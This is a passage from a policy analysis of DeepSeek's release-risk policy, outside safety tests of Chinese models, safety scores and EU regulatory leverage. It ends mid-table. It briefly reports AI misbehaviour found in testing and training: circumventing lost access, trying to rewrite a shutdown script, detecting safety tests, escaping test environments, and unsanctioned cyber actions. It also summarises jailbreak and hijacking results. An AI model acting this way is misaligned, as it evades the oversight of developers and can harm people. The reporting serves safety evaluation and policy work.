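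| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Red-line analysis; for the weights, also a documented safety margin below the red line and the ethics committee's consent |

The safety margin is the gap between the risk that remains after DeepSeek adds safeguards and the level it considers unacceptable, as Exame explains. If DeepSeek cannot show a sufficient margin, it can delay the release of the weights, substitute another version or limit some of the model's abilities, according to the Russian business site Inc. Russia. It could still offer the model through its website and API, because each channel needs its own approval.

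Accounts of the L3 rule differ slightly. ITHome's Chinese summary states that DeepSeek must not publish the weights without the margin, whereas *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* quotes, in Bulgarian translation, a line saying that an open release "may" be stopped. The Chinese summary is probably more reliable because it involves one fewer translation.

The accounts also differ on which models must be tested without filters. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) and ChinaTechNews describe the test as a requirement for every open-weight candidate, but ITHome lists it only from L2 upwards. The test is an improvement on checking only the company's chatbot.

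DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, and the team that evaluates a model must be independent of the team that manages its release. Future model cards, the documents that accompany each release, will list the risks DeepSeek evaluated and its reasons for publishing. DeepSeek also intends to weigh the benefits of open weights, such as letting security teams run a model on their own machines to find flaws. It has not announced that it will withhold any particular model.

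### An invented model on the three levels

Suppose DeepSeek finishes a model, X, and scores its dangerous abilities from 0 to 100. The scale is only illustrative, because the policy relies on expert judgement and sets no fixed numerical limits.

| Risk area | Best open-weight model | Best closed model | Model X | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 40 | 70 | 52 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological | 55 | 80 | 50 | L1 |
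| Harmful manipulation | 60 | 74 | 75 | L3 |
| Loss of control | 30 | 50 | 28 | L1 |

X is far behind the best closed model in three areas, but its manipulation score is enough to prevent an automatic release of its weights. DeepSeek could still approve the hosted service, where its filters would apply.

To assess the weights, the evaluators would switch off those filters and test X again. Suppose they place the red line for manipulation at 90, and further training lowers X's score from 75 to 70. X is now 20 points below the red line and scores lower than the best closed model, so DeepSeek might reclassify it as L2. If the company kept it at L3, the committee would have to decide whether a 20-point margin was enough. Another committee could reasonably decide otherwise based on the same results.

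Suppose that the further training had failed, leaving X at 75, and that a month later a rival published the weights of a model that scored 55 for cyberattacks and 76 for manipulation. X would fall to L1 in all four areas, and DeepSeek could publish X's weights under standard procedures, even though X would be as dangerous as before.

### Weaknesses of the policy

There is a reasonable argument for a limit that moves in this way. If attackers can already download a better hacking model for free, withholding a weaker one does little to protect the public. The relevant risk is the additional risk from one more release, which is often small.

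The argument is weaker over a series of releases. Each laboratory that publishes a stronger model makes it easier for the others to publish models just below it, so the least careful laboratory can set the standard for all of them. A weaker model can also add risk if it is cheaper to run or easier to retrain. DeepSeek's red lines are meant to set a fixed limit, but accounts of the policy mention a red-line analysis only from L2 upwards. If a rival published a model that crossed one of these lines, DeepSeek could apparently release a slightly weaker model as L1, even if it crossed the same line.

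For now, L3 may rarely apply. Chinese models trail the best closed ones by some months, including in hacking, so a new DeepSeek model is more likely to be at L1 or L2. But DeepSeek's method of comparison could make L3 apply sooner. It tests its own models without filters and can test closed models only through their APIs, where the developer may block dangerous requests. A closed model could therefore look weaker than it is, which would move DeepSeek's own model up a level and unintentionally make the policy stricter.

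DeepSeek's test for downloadable models also looks incomplete, because it leaves the model's trained refusals in place even though users can weaken them. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, then measured the result. None of the accounts of DeepSeek's policy describes a test of this kind.

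Outsiders will also find it hard to check the most important decisions. Actualno reports that DeepSeek only has to document the safety margin internally, and the company does not promise to publish its full analysis for L3 models. DeepSeek's own staff assign the levels and a company committee approves the weights. The press accounts mention no outside evaluator who must see the evidence.

The levels also apply only once a model is ready for release. They would not have prevented the training incidents that DeepSeek has reported, such as one in which a model lost access to GitHub and found another way to reach it. The policy is meant to cover a model's whole life, but the accounts describe no level at which DeepSeek would stop training or restrict use inside the company.

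### Where DeepSeek's ideas may have come from

No account of the policy reports a citation of EU law or of any Western company's framework. The only named source is the Shanghai and Concordia framework. But much of the policy closely resembles the AI Act and its Code of Practice:

- The Act defines systemic risk through the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. DeepSeek's definition, as ITHome reports it, refers to "high-impact dual-use capabilities".
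- The Code requires its signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. DeepSeek has the same four areas without radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Code signatories must allow for a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and must publish a summary of their framework where this helps to reduce risk. DeepSeek requires a safety margin and has published a "policy summary".

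The L1 rule also has a European parallel. METR (2025) published a framework text based largely on the Code. Its strict security requirements apply only to models at least as capable as some open-weight model on the market. A developer gains little by guarding weights when better ones are free to download. DeepSeek applies the same reasoning to publishing weights. Comparing a model with both open and closed models is less distinctively European, since OpenAI also did this when deciding whether to publish gpt-oss.

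DeepSeek could have found some of this elsewhere. The Shanghai framework covers the same main dangers, and engineers in many fields use safety margins. But the first version of that framework treated systemic risk as one category among several, while DeepSeek, like the EU, uses the term for the whole subject. Someone at DeepSeek probably read the Code or a text that drew on it.

The timing would fit a response to European pressure. The Commission sent its first formal questions in August 2026, and DeepSeek may have expected to receive some because its V4-Pro model is close to the Act's compute threshold for systemic risk. But the Commission has not said whether DeepSeek received any, and DeepSeek could have used the Code as a template simply to write a good framework.

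Framework 3.0 came out in September and would explain the timing just as well. It fits DeepSeek's concern with loss of control, but not its sorting of models by comparison with rivals. Chinese regulation probably explains the committee better. China's 2023 rules on ethics reviews in science and technology require a review committee to have at least seven members, the same minimum DeepSeek adopted.

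The draft export rules are a less likely source for the contents, because DeepSeek's levels don't directly use any of the rules' tests for large models. Still, talks with officials could have persuaded the company that it needed a procedure for withholding weights. *China Weighs Limits on the AI Models American Companies Love* (Huang and Li, July 2026) reported that officials were considering stricter reviews before launch. If a review found sensitive technology, a laboratory might have to delay public release or restrict access for some users, such as foreign companies.

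The Commerce Ministry's meetings that summer included Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, but apparently not DeepSeek, according to the Russian-language site InfoCity, which relayed a Reuters report. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* suggested two signs of state intervention: laboratories no longer publishing their best models, and open weights containing limits required by the government. Actualno reports that Alibaba and Tencent have since released advanced models with reduced offensive hacking abilities, but does not say that officials requested the reductions. If the companies made this choice themselves, they did so without publishing a framework like DeepSeek's.

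DeepSeek's interest in these risks predates the events of 2026. In September 2025 the South China Morning Post (2025) reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the company had run internal tests for frontier risks, including self-replication. A public document on DeepSeek's website, *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*, explained how its models worked so that users could avoid the risks of improper use. By the time of the new policy, the company had been testing for at least a year without publishing the results.

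Two outside assessments also came out before or around the time of the policy. About a week before it, Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its shutdown script, but a report that recent can hardly have prompted a 12-page policy with new approval procedures. Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety company, found that DeepSeek's version 4.1 was much safer than its predecessors but sometimes put finishing a task ahead of the restrictions on it, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*. DeepSeek might have seen similar behaviour in its own tests, which would have given it a reason to act without prompting from abroad.

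The most plausible account is that DeepSeek was already testing for some of the dangers, Beijing made them a respectable subject in 2026, and much of the vocabulary came from European documents or Chinese texts based on them. Whether European enforcement also led the company to act sooner is an open question. DeepSeek has not yet withheld or delayed a model under the policy, so there is no decision against its commercial interest to examine.

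### Convergence or reputation

The case for real convergence rests on how specific the promises have become, since a company interested only in appearances could have written something much vaguer. In 2024 DeepSeek promised "appropriate safety measures" for open-source models, and two years later it listed conditions under which it would withhold weights. That commitment also put one of its main commercial advantages at risk. Many companies use DeepSeek because they can run its models on their own machines, and Inc. Russia points out that they could switch to Alibaba or Moonshot if DeepSeek stopped publishing its best models.

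DeepSeek also had good reasons to want a better reputation. American civilian agencies have to remove its products, and the White House was preparing to ban specific Chinese open models on national security grounds, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. A published policy gives DeepSeek something to show foreign officials and nervous customers. The company was also taking a more public role in discussing AI risk. The Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai, in *AI trở thành vấn đề an ninh quốc tế*, listed DeepSeek and Moonshot among the companies due to address the UN Security Council on the subject in September 2026.

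The industry's record also supports the sceptics. Actualno reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety test results for only 3.6% of them, or about 31. Under its new policy, DeepSeek promises a statement with each model but not the full test results.

A company that wants a good reputation may still keep its promises if outsiders can catch it breaking them. Outsiders can check part of DeepSeek's policy. Anyone can see whether a new model card contains the required statement, and an independent tester can download the weights, compare the model with the best open models, and judge which level DeepSeek should have assigned. The safety margin is much harder to check, because DeepSeek could publish an L3 model and say that its committee had found the margin sufficient, without showing the evidence.

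## Testing by outsiders and published safety scores

Anyone with enough hardware can test a Chinese model whose weights are public, without asking the laboratory that built it. Foreign government institutes can therefore test these models for dangerous capabilities and publish the results. Customers, journalists and regulators may react to a bad result, and the developer may fix the fault to protect its sales or reputation.

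A test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how quickly outsiders can act. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. The assessment reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Moonshot had four days left to strengthen the safeguards or postpone the release, but it published the weights anyway.

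### What outside tests miss

Outsiders cannot test a model that a laboratory has not released, or see how engineers use it inside the company. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) points out that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a private research environment, before any outside audit could have taken place. A Chinese laboratory could have the same kind of accident with a model that nobody outside has seen. Outsiders know about misbehaviour during training only from the laboratories' own papers.

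Keeping weights private reduces the risk of misuse but also makes testing harder. An outside tester cannot switch off the filters on Alibaba's newest Qwen, for example, or retrain the model to see how easily its refusals can be removed.

Models have also begun to recognise tests. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that Neo Research, a testing group, found that Chinese models had gone within a few months from almost never recognising a test to doing so nearly as often as American ones. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. According to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, this is worse than an ordinary failure because a failed test at least reveals the fault, whereas a model that passes because it has detected the test may behave differently with real users. Laboratories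 that test their own models have the same problem.

### What the laboratories publish

Outside tests would matter less if the laboratories published enough results themselves. SemiAnalysis, the California research firm whose count of 857 models came up earlier, looked for such results from nine companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. Its audit, which appeared in October 2026, covered releases from 2021 to 15 September 2026. The Indian Express, carrying a Reuters report, gives the main figures:

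- 31 releases (3.6%) had a published safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to the specific model.
- Nine of those (1.1% of all releases) had the result available at or before launch.
- 813 releases had no safety disclosure at all.

The other 13 presumably came with some safety information that was too vague to count. SemiAnalysis accepted only a number or a substantive finding about a named model, on subjects such as harmful output, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities or resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals). A statement that the company had trained or evaluated the model for safety was not enough.

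The researchers also did not apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions, according to the Arabic news site Arab48 (2026). If a company released a model in eight sizes and published a thorough test of the largest, SemiAnalysis would count one disclosure and seven models without one. The total also includes 116 research models and 741 intended for products. The 3.6% therefore probably understates how often the companies test and report on their most important models.

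Two other findings are more damaging because they depend less on how one counts versions. Of the 31 results, 22 came out only after launch, when users might already have downloaded the model. SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for all three risk areas (cyber, biological and loss of control).

SemiAnalysis did not do the same count for American companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish system cards for some major models, but American companies also release many small models and variants, so nobody knows what percentage the same method would give for them. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking the Chinese companies by their percentages, since they name sizes and versions differently. A missing result also does not mean that a laboratory ran no test. DeepSeek, for example, ran tests in 2025 that it did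 not publish.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit that campaigns for tighter limits on advanced AI, compares companies across countries in its *AI Safety Index*. For the summer 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Each reviewer decided how to weight the indicators, and FLI averaged the grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

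| Company | Country | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D |
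| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

The American companies average 1.78 and the Chinese companies 0.74, but the gap between Anthropic and xAI is about twice the gap between those averages. Z.ai and Alibaba also scored higher than xAI and Mistral, so buyers can't assume that a Western model comes from a more careful company.

All three Chinese companies failed risk assessment, their worst area, which covers dangerous-capability tests and outside testing. They did better on current harms, where Z.ai and Alibaba beat Meta, perhaps because Chinese regulators already make them test for harmful output. FLI attributes much of the Chinese companies' overall ratings to Chinese regulation and credits them with little initiative of their own.

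At scores this low, the 0.01 gap between Z.ai and Alibaba means nothing. Companies also earn marks for engaging with FLI itself. One indicator is whether a company answered FLI's survey, which Z.ai did and DeepSeek and Alibaba did not. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that FLI organised. A company could lose marks on both and still run good tests in private. DeepSeek's F for safety frameworks is out of date, because the company published its policy six months after the cut-off.

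### Whether companies kept their pledges

FLI's evidence shows that Z.ai missed the Seoul pledge's deadline for publishing a safety framework and still had none by June 2026. FLI was also still urging Mistral, a French company that had signed the same pledge, to publish a full framework.

It is harder to say whether companies kept the Chinese industry pledge of December 2024. SemiAnalysis's count includes nearly four years of releases from before the pledge. The signatories also promised to disclose their safety measures in general, not the results for each model. DeepSeek's public document on training, for example, describes safety evaluations, simulated attacks, automatic filters and human review of data. That could satisfy the pledge, but SemiAnalysis would not count it. The low number of published results is therefore better evidence of how little the pledge required than of whether companies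 broke it.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a red line. They did so before anyone could test those pledges. A Chinese laboratory looking to these companies for an example in 2026 would have found detailed frameworks with a weaker commitment to stop.

### American and British tests

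In its first large comparison, in 2025, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Besides the jailbreaking described earlier, it tested for hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. DeepSeek-based agents were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions, a figure that the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) cites.

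The next two evaluations dealt mainly with ability. CAISI (2025) tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking that November and found it the most capable Chinese model at its release. It solved 40% of the hacking exercises in Cybench, compared with 73.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5. CAISI also found that the model agreed with Communist Party talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English. The published summary includes no test of whether the model would refuse dangerous requests.

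In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five areas. It judged the model the best from China so far but about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Today (2026). A buyer can use such a result to judge how good the model is, but not how well its safeguards work.

The joint test of Kimi K3 covered both, though only for hacking. The two institutes used ExploitBench, in which a model tries to exploit 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. K3 scored 32%, ahead of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (24%), previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target. The strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

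The institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders, and the test did not penalize K3 for setting off alarms, so the result does not show that K3 could break into a well-run company. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

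The comparison with American models needs care because the institutes switched off those models' safeguards to measure their full ability, while K3 attempted the attacks with its safeguards on. The American models are well ahead in ability, but the public gets them with safeguards on, so an attacker might get more help from K3 than from a stronger model that refuses.

Private companies test Chinese models too, and their results can be very different. According to TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge*, Holistic AI, which sells software for managing AI risks, found that MiniMax's M2 and Anthropic's Claude resisted every jailbreak it tried, while Kimi K2 resisted only 42%. The spread among Chinese models was far wider than the gap between the best Chinese and American ones.

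DeepSeek's model resisted 87% of the jailbreaks Holistic AI tried, but CAISI's jailbreaks had nearly always worked on DeepSeek models. The testers used different versions, but their choice of jailbreaks probably explains most of the difference. A safety score is therefore difficult to interpret without knowing how hard the tester tried to get past the safeguards, and scores from different testers can rarely be ranked together.

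### Tests by Chinese organisations

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, has run a safety benchmark since April 2024. In July 2025 it released results for 15 models: nine from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that the tests covered models that write computer code, and that most of these models lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks.

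CAICT published most of its detailed results without naming the models. A customer could learn that two of the 15 models were high-risk but not which two, so the results put little commercial pressure on any one developer. The developers may still have received their own results privately, and CAICT, as a ministry's think tank, can also influence them through regulators. Anonymity may also have made companies more willing to take part.

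The 2026 programme could be more useful to buyers. CAICT invited companies to register for tests in June and July, and planned to issue certificates and publicise results afterwards. The tests cover coding models, development platforms, smartphones with AI, agents and how independently an AI can write software. But registration is voluntary, so companies that expect a bad result can stay away. A foreign institute that downloads a model's weights can test it without the company having to register.

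Concordia AI names the companies it monitors. Its platform began in 2025 with models from 15 developers worldwide, including OpenAI and DeepSeek, and tracks cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* explains that one-off tests by outsiders do not show how risks change over time.

In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety against loss of control had stalled. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold, according to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. Concordia AI had launched a new version of its platform in July, so a change in method may account for part of the rise.

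The Shanghai AI Laboratory also keeps testing models against its own red and yellow lines. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), published in February, gives an updated assessment. Its co-author Zhou Bowen now leads the official standards group on AI safety, so these tests have a more direct route into Chinese rules than anything from London or Washington.

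Testers in China and the United States have found models that resisted shutdown, and models from both countries have got out of test environments. The company Frontier Security ran its test of Kimi K3 independently, using software that UK AISI makes freely available (Insurance Journal, 2026), though some news stories attributed the test to the British government.

### Whether testers from rival states are fair

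Chinese companies have reasons to distrust CAISI. CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which also administers export controls on chips. Its 2025 test of DeepSeek served a White House plan to assess foreign AI and secure American leadership, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. American commentators have also used its results to argue for keeping China behind. A Lawfare article inferred a gap of about six months from the K3 test and, in the same passage, recommended stronger chip controls.

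CNAS wants the Commerce Department to publish a national security assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of release. UK AISI and CAISI took a week to publish a preliminary test of only K3's hacking ability, and CAISI took five weeks to report on Kimi K2 Thinking. A three-day assessment would have to rely on a few quick tests. If Washington published such assessments only for Chinese models, Chinese laboratories could easily dismiss them as trade policy.

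The scores look fairer than this suggests. CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on one of its two mathematics tests, 93.1% to 91.8%. It put V4 Pro eight months behind, while DeepSeek admitted in its own technical paper to a lag of about three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The two used different tests but agreed that V4 was behind. Any bias at CAISI probably affects its choice of tests more than its scoring. For instance, it measures agreement with Communist Party talking points, a test that was unlikely to favor a Chinese model.

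UK AISI has also embarrassed American companies. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that during one of its own cyber evaluations, UK AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, some against real people and organisations. UK AISI published this even though it also reflected badly on its own containment. FLI gave failing grades to an American and a European company, and one of its reviewers was Zeng Yi of the Beijing AI safety institute.

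Chinese testers have found some of the same weaknesses. CAICT's complaint about coding models is close to what the British and American institutes later said about K3. Anyone who doubts a foreign result can also download the weights and repeat the public tests, though some benchmarks are private. A Chinese laboratory would probably find results from Beijing harder to dismiss than results from Washington, even if both came from the same test.

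### What laboratories changed after a published result

The clearest example of a Chinese lab responding to outside scrutiny involves disclosure. When DeepSeek submitted a paper on its R1 model to *Nature*, the peer reviewers objected to the lack of information about safety. In direct response, DeepSeek added a section on how it had tested the model and how R1 compared with rivals, and the journal published the paper in September 2025. But the reviewers had leverage that a government institute usually lacks, because DeepSeek wanted to publish in *Nature*. The section also appeared eight months after the model was released.

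Moonshot is a more ambiguous case. UK AISI and CAISI criticised Kimi K3's safeguards in July 2026, and Frontier Security complained in August that the model lacked guardrails. Ding and Anderson reported in Bloomberg in November that Moonshot then cut back the offensive hacking abilities of its next model, K3.1 Pro. The change addressed the testers' main concern but made the model less useful to some customers.

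But Tencent also removed hacking functions from its Hy4 model that autumn, and Alibaba withheld the weights of its new Qwen. Beijing's draft ban on exporting AI tools for cyberattacks explains changes at three companies more readily than a test of Kimi does, and Ding and Anderson link the changes to the draft. It appeared on 16 October, and by 29 October Concordia AI was already reporting that Moonshot had curbed Kimi's offensive abilities. If Moonshot did this by removing hacking material from the training data, it probably started before the draft appeared. It could then have been responding to the July test, to news that month that Beijing was considering controls, or to both. The evidence shows only that the test may have contributed.

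Z.ai's case avoids part of this problem because it came before the draft. Z.ai carried out security reviews of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights in August. Weeks earlier, UK AISI and CAISI had described its predecessor, GLM-5.2, as the open-weight model with the strongest hacking abilities as of June. But they had tested GLM-5.2 mainly as a comparison for K3. Z.ai also took part in the Commerce Ministry's meetings that summer, and it had its own evidence of GLM-5.3's hacking abilities because the model was finding real vulnerabilities.

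Published tests suggest that DeepSeek's safeguards improved slowly. CAISI reported weaknesses in them in 2025, and in July 2026 UK AISI could still get around the protections against cyber misuse fairly easily, according to AI Under Heaven. By the time Fangcun AI reported the improvement in V4.1, criminals had given DeepSeek a reason besides the tests to strengthen its safeguards. The security company CrowdStrike reported in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

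## Access to foreign customers as an incentive

A foreign government that cannot collect a fine from a laboratory in Hangzhou may still be able to deprive it of customers. Several laboratories seek growth abroad, and a company that wants to sell in Europe has a reason to follow European rules even if nobody could force it to. Anu Bradford (2012) gave the best-known account of this mechanism in *The Brussels Effect*, arguing that the EU spreads its rules around the world through the appeal of its market, without needing other governments to agree.

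### The five conditions

The Brussels effect has two forms. In the de facto form, a company changes its product to satisfy EU law and then sells the same product everywhere, because keeping two versions would cost more. In the de jure form, other governments copy the EU's law, sometimes because local companies that already follow it lobby for it. Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, gives five conditions for the de facto form, all of which a jurisdiction must meet:

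- **Market size.** The market is so large that foreign companies cannot afford to leave it.
- **Regulatory capacity.** The jurisdiction has institutions with the expertise and powers to enforce its rules.
- **Strict rules.** A company that satisfies the strictest regulator can usually sell elsewhere without further changes.
- **Targets that cannot easily leave.** Investors can move their money to a country with lighter rules, but consumers stay where they are, and companies have to follow the rules that apply there.
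- **Products that are costly to split by market.** The cause may be technical, legal or a matter of scale. Some companies could split their products but prefer a uniform global brand.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied these ideas to the draft AI Act, before the EU had written its rules for general-purpose models. They expected a de facto effect for parts of the Act, including its requirements on risk management, record-keeping and cybersecurity. Much depends on how early in development a rule requires changes. If a rule changes a basic feature early on, a company that wants a non-compliant version for other markets must maintain two lines of development from then on, whereas a notice or label can be added at the end.

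A hosted Chinese service and a set of open weights meet different conditions.

| Condition | Hosted Chinese service | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Market size | Met if the laboratory has, or wants, paying customers in the EU | Weak, because downloads bring in no direct income |
| Regulatory capacity | Partly met: the Commission can demand records and restrict the service, but has few staff | Partly met: the Commission can test the files but cannot recall copies |
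| Strict rules | Met for models with systemic risk | Met for models with systemic risk; others are exempt from many duties |
| Targets that cannot leave | Partly met: customers stay in Europe, but the laboratory can withdraw | Not met, because users can get the files elsewhere |
| Costly to split | Mostly not met, because filters, notices and data storage can differ by country | Met, because everyone downloads the same files |

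The EU can cut off a hosted service's access to European customers, but the developer can comply by offering a special version for Europeans. DeepSeek did roughly this when it added a European section to its privacy policy. An open-weight model made safer for Europe would be safer everywhere, but a laboratory that only publishes weights loses little by ignoring European law.

Dangerous-capability tests are easier to extend to other markets than privacy corrections. A laboratory that has paid to test a model for the EU saves nothing by ignoring the result in its decisions elsewhere. Withholding a change in training from other markets also saves nothing, but leaving off a filter that runs on the company's servers can save money. Getting the laboratory to run the first test is harder than getting it to use the result elsewhere.

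The de jure form does not require a laboratory to have European customers. Siegmann and Anderljung thought China more likely than the United States to copy parts of the EU's AI law, because it had adopted many EU-inspired laws before. They also noted that China's own early AI rules left less room for this. The European vocabulary in DeepSeek's risk management policy looks like similar copying by a company. It is better evidence that the EU exerts influence as a source of templates than that it does so as a market.

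### When compliance pays

A company that cares only about money complies with a foreign rule when

p × L > C

Here p is the chance that the regulator enforces the rule against the company, L is what the company would lose through fines and exclusion from the market, and C is the cost of complying. Dividing both sides by L gives C/L, the chance of enforcement above which complying costs less than the expected loss.

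In a hypothetical example with invented figures, two laboratories have each built a model with systemic risk. Each would spend €10 million on tests, documentation and staff to comply, and could be fined €15 million. Firm A sells hosted access to European companies and would lose €45 million in profit if the EU shut it out. Firm B only publishes weights and has almost no European income.

| | Firm A: hosted access | Firm B: weights only |
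|---|---|---|
| Fine | €15 million | €15 million |
| Lost profit from exclusion | €45 million | €1 million |
| L | €60 million | €16 million |
| p | 40% | 5% |
| p × L | €24 million | €0.8 million |
| C | €10 million | €10 million |
| Decision | Comply | Ignore the rule |
| Chance of enforcement needed (C/L) | 17% | 63% |

Firm A would comply even if it thought the EU would probably never act, but Firm B would comply only if it thought enforcement was more likely than not. A company with no staff or bank account in Europe is unlikely to think so. Doubling the fine to €30 million would lower the chance of enforcement needed for B to comply to 32%, still far above 5%. For a company like B, a larger fine achieves little unless the EU also finds a way to collect it.

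Even if the inequality holds, Firm A may comply only in Europe. If a separate European version costs €6 million and a single compliant version for everyone costs €10 million, A will choose the European version, and the rule will not affect its products elsewhere. Bradford's fifth condition determines whether A complies worldwide.

The formula simplifies real cases. A fine and an exclusion from the market are not equally likely, and Italy's block on DeepSeek shows that a regulator can exclude a company without collecting a fine. C rises if the regulator asks for records that Chinese law forbids the company to hand over. It falls if compliance wins customers, and Siegmann and Anderljung expect some buyers to treat compliance as a sign that a product is trustworthy. The formula may hardly apply to DeepSeek, since its investors appear willing to fund it without a conventional business model.

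EU enforcement so far gives some evidence of how likely a Chinese company is to be fined. American companies have paid 83% of all fines under the GDPR, according to *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China*, a paper from ITIF, a Washington think tank that opposes such rules. The EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms, covers five American companies and only one Chinese service. ITIF regards this as discrimination, because American companies supply only 10% of the EU's imports of information and communications services. But several of them sell to Europeans through Irish subsidiaries, whose sales the import figures would partly miss. A subsidiary also makes a company easier to fine. Ireland's privacy regulator fined TikTok €530 million in May 2025, so Chinese ownership does not protect a company that has offices and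 revenue in Europe.

### Where the users are

The size of L depends on how much a laboratory has to lose in the places that make demands. *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, a RAND Corporation study (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), estimates this using traffic from 135 countries to seven American and thirteen Chinese chatbot sites. In the two months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, visits to the Chinese sites rose by 460%, and their share of visits to all twenty sites rose from 3% to 13%.

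Chinese models made most of their gains in developing countries and in countries with close political and economic ties to China. They received more than 20% of visits in 11 countries and more than 10% in 30. Few of those countries' governments are likely to ask for dangerous-capability tests soon, so the laboratories' fastest growth in users came where Western governments have the least influence over access.

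The surge partly faded. By August 2025 American sites again had about 93% of visits, leaving at most 7% for Chinese sites. But total visits had more than tripled since April 2024, to nearly 8.2 billion a month, so Chinese sites could still have had many more users than before R1, even with a smaller share.

Later figures are higher but measure different things. TrendForce's *Chinese AI Models Reportedly Hit ~15% Global Share in Nov. 2025* (2026) cites an estimate by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that Chinese generative AI had about 15% of the world market that month, up from around 1% a year earlier. The South China Morning Post's *China's open-source models make up 30% of global AI usage* (2025) gives a figure of 30%. That figure comes from a report by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenRouter, a service that routes developers' requests to many different models, according to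 ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*. Developers who use OpenRouter can switch models easily and tend to watch prices, so its traffic probably overstates the Chinese share of all use.

Web traffic, by contrast, understates the use of Chinese models. Conversable Economist's *US China Competition for AI Markets* (2026) notes that it misses anyone who downloads a model and runs it privately, and open weights are the main way Chinese models reach foreign companies. Chinese models probably have a small share of the world's chatbot visits and a much larger share of use by developers.

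Many of these users also bring in no money. Wang and Siler-Evans estimate that Chinese models are priced at between a sixth and a quarter of what their American rivals charge, but most people use free versions, so the difference doesn't affect them. A laboratory that loses a million free users in Italy loses attention and perhaps some useful data, but it also saves the cost of answering their questions.

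### Where the revenue comes from

Company accounts are a better guide to what a laboratory would lose without access to foreign customers. Two of the start-ups publish accounts because they are listed in Hong Kong. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports revenue of $116.6 million, 60.8% of it from outside mainland China.

| MiniMax revenue | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
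|---|---|---|---|
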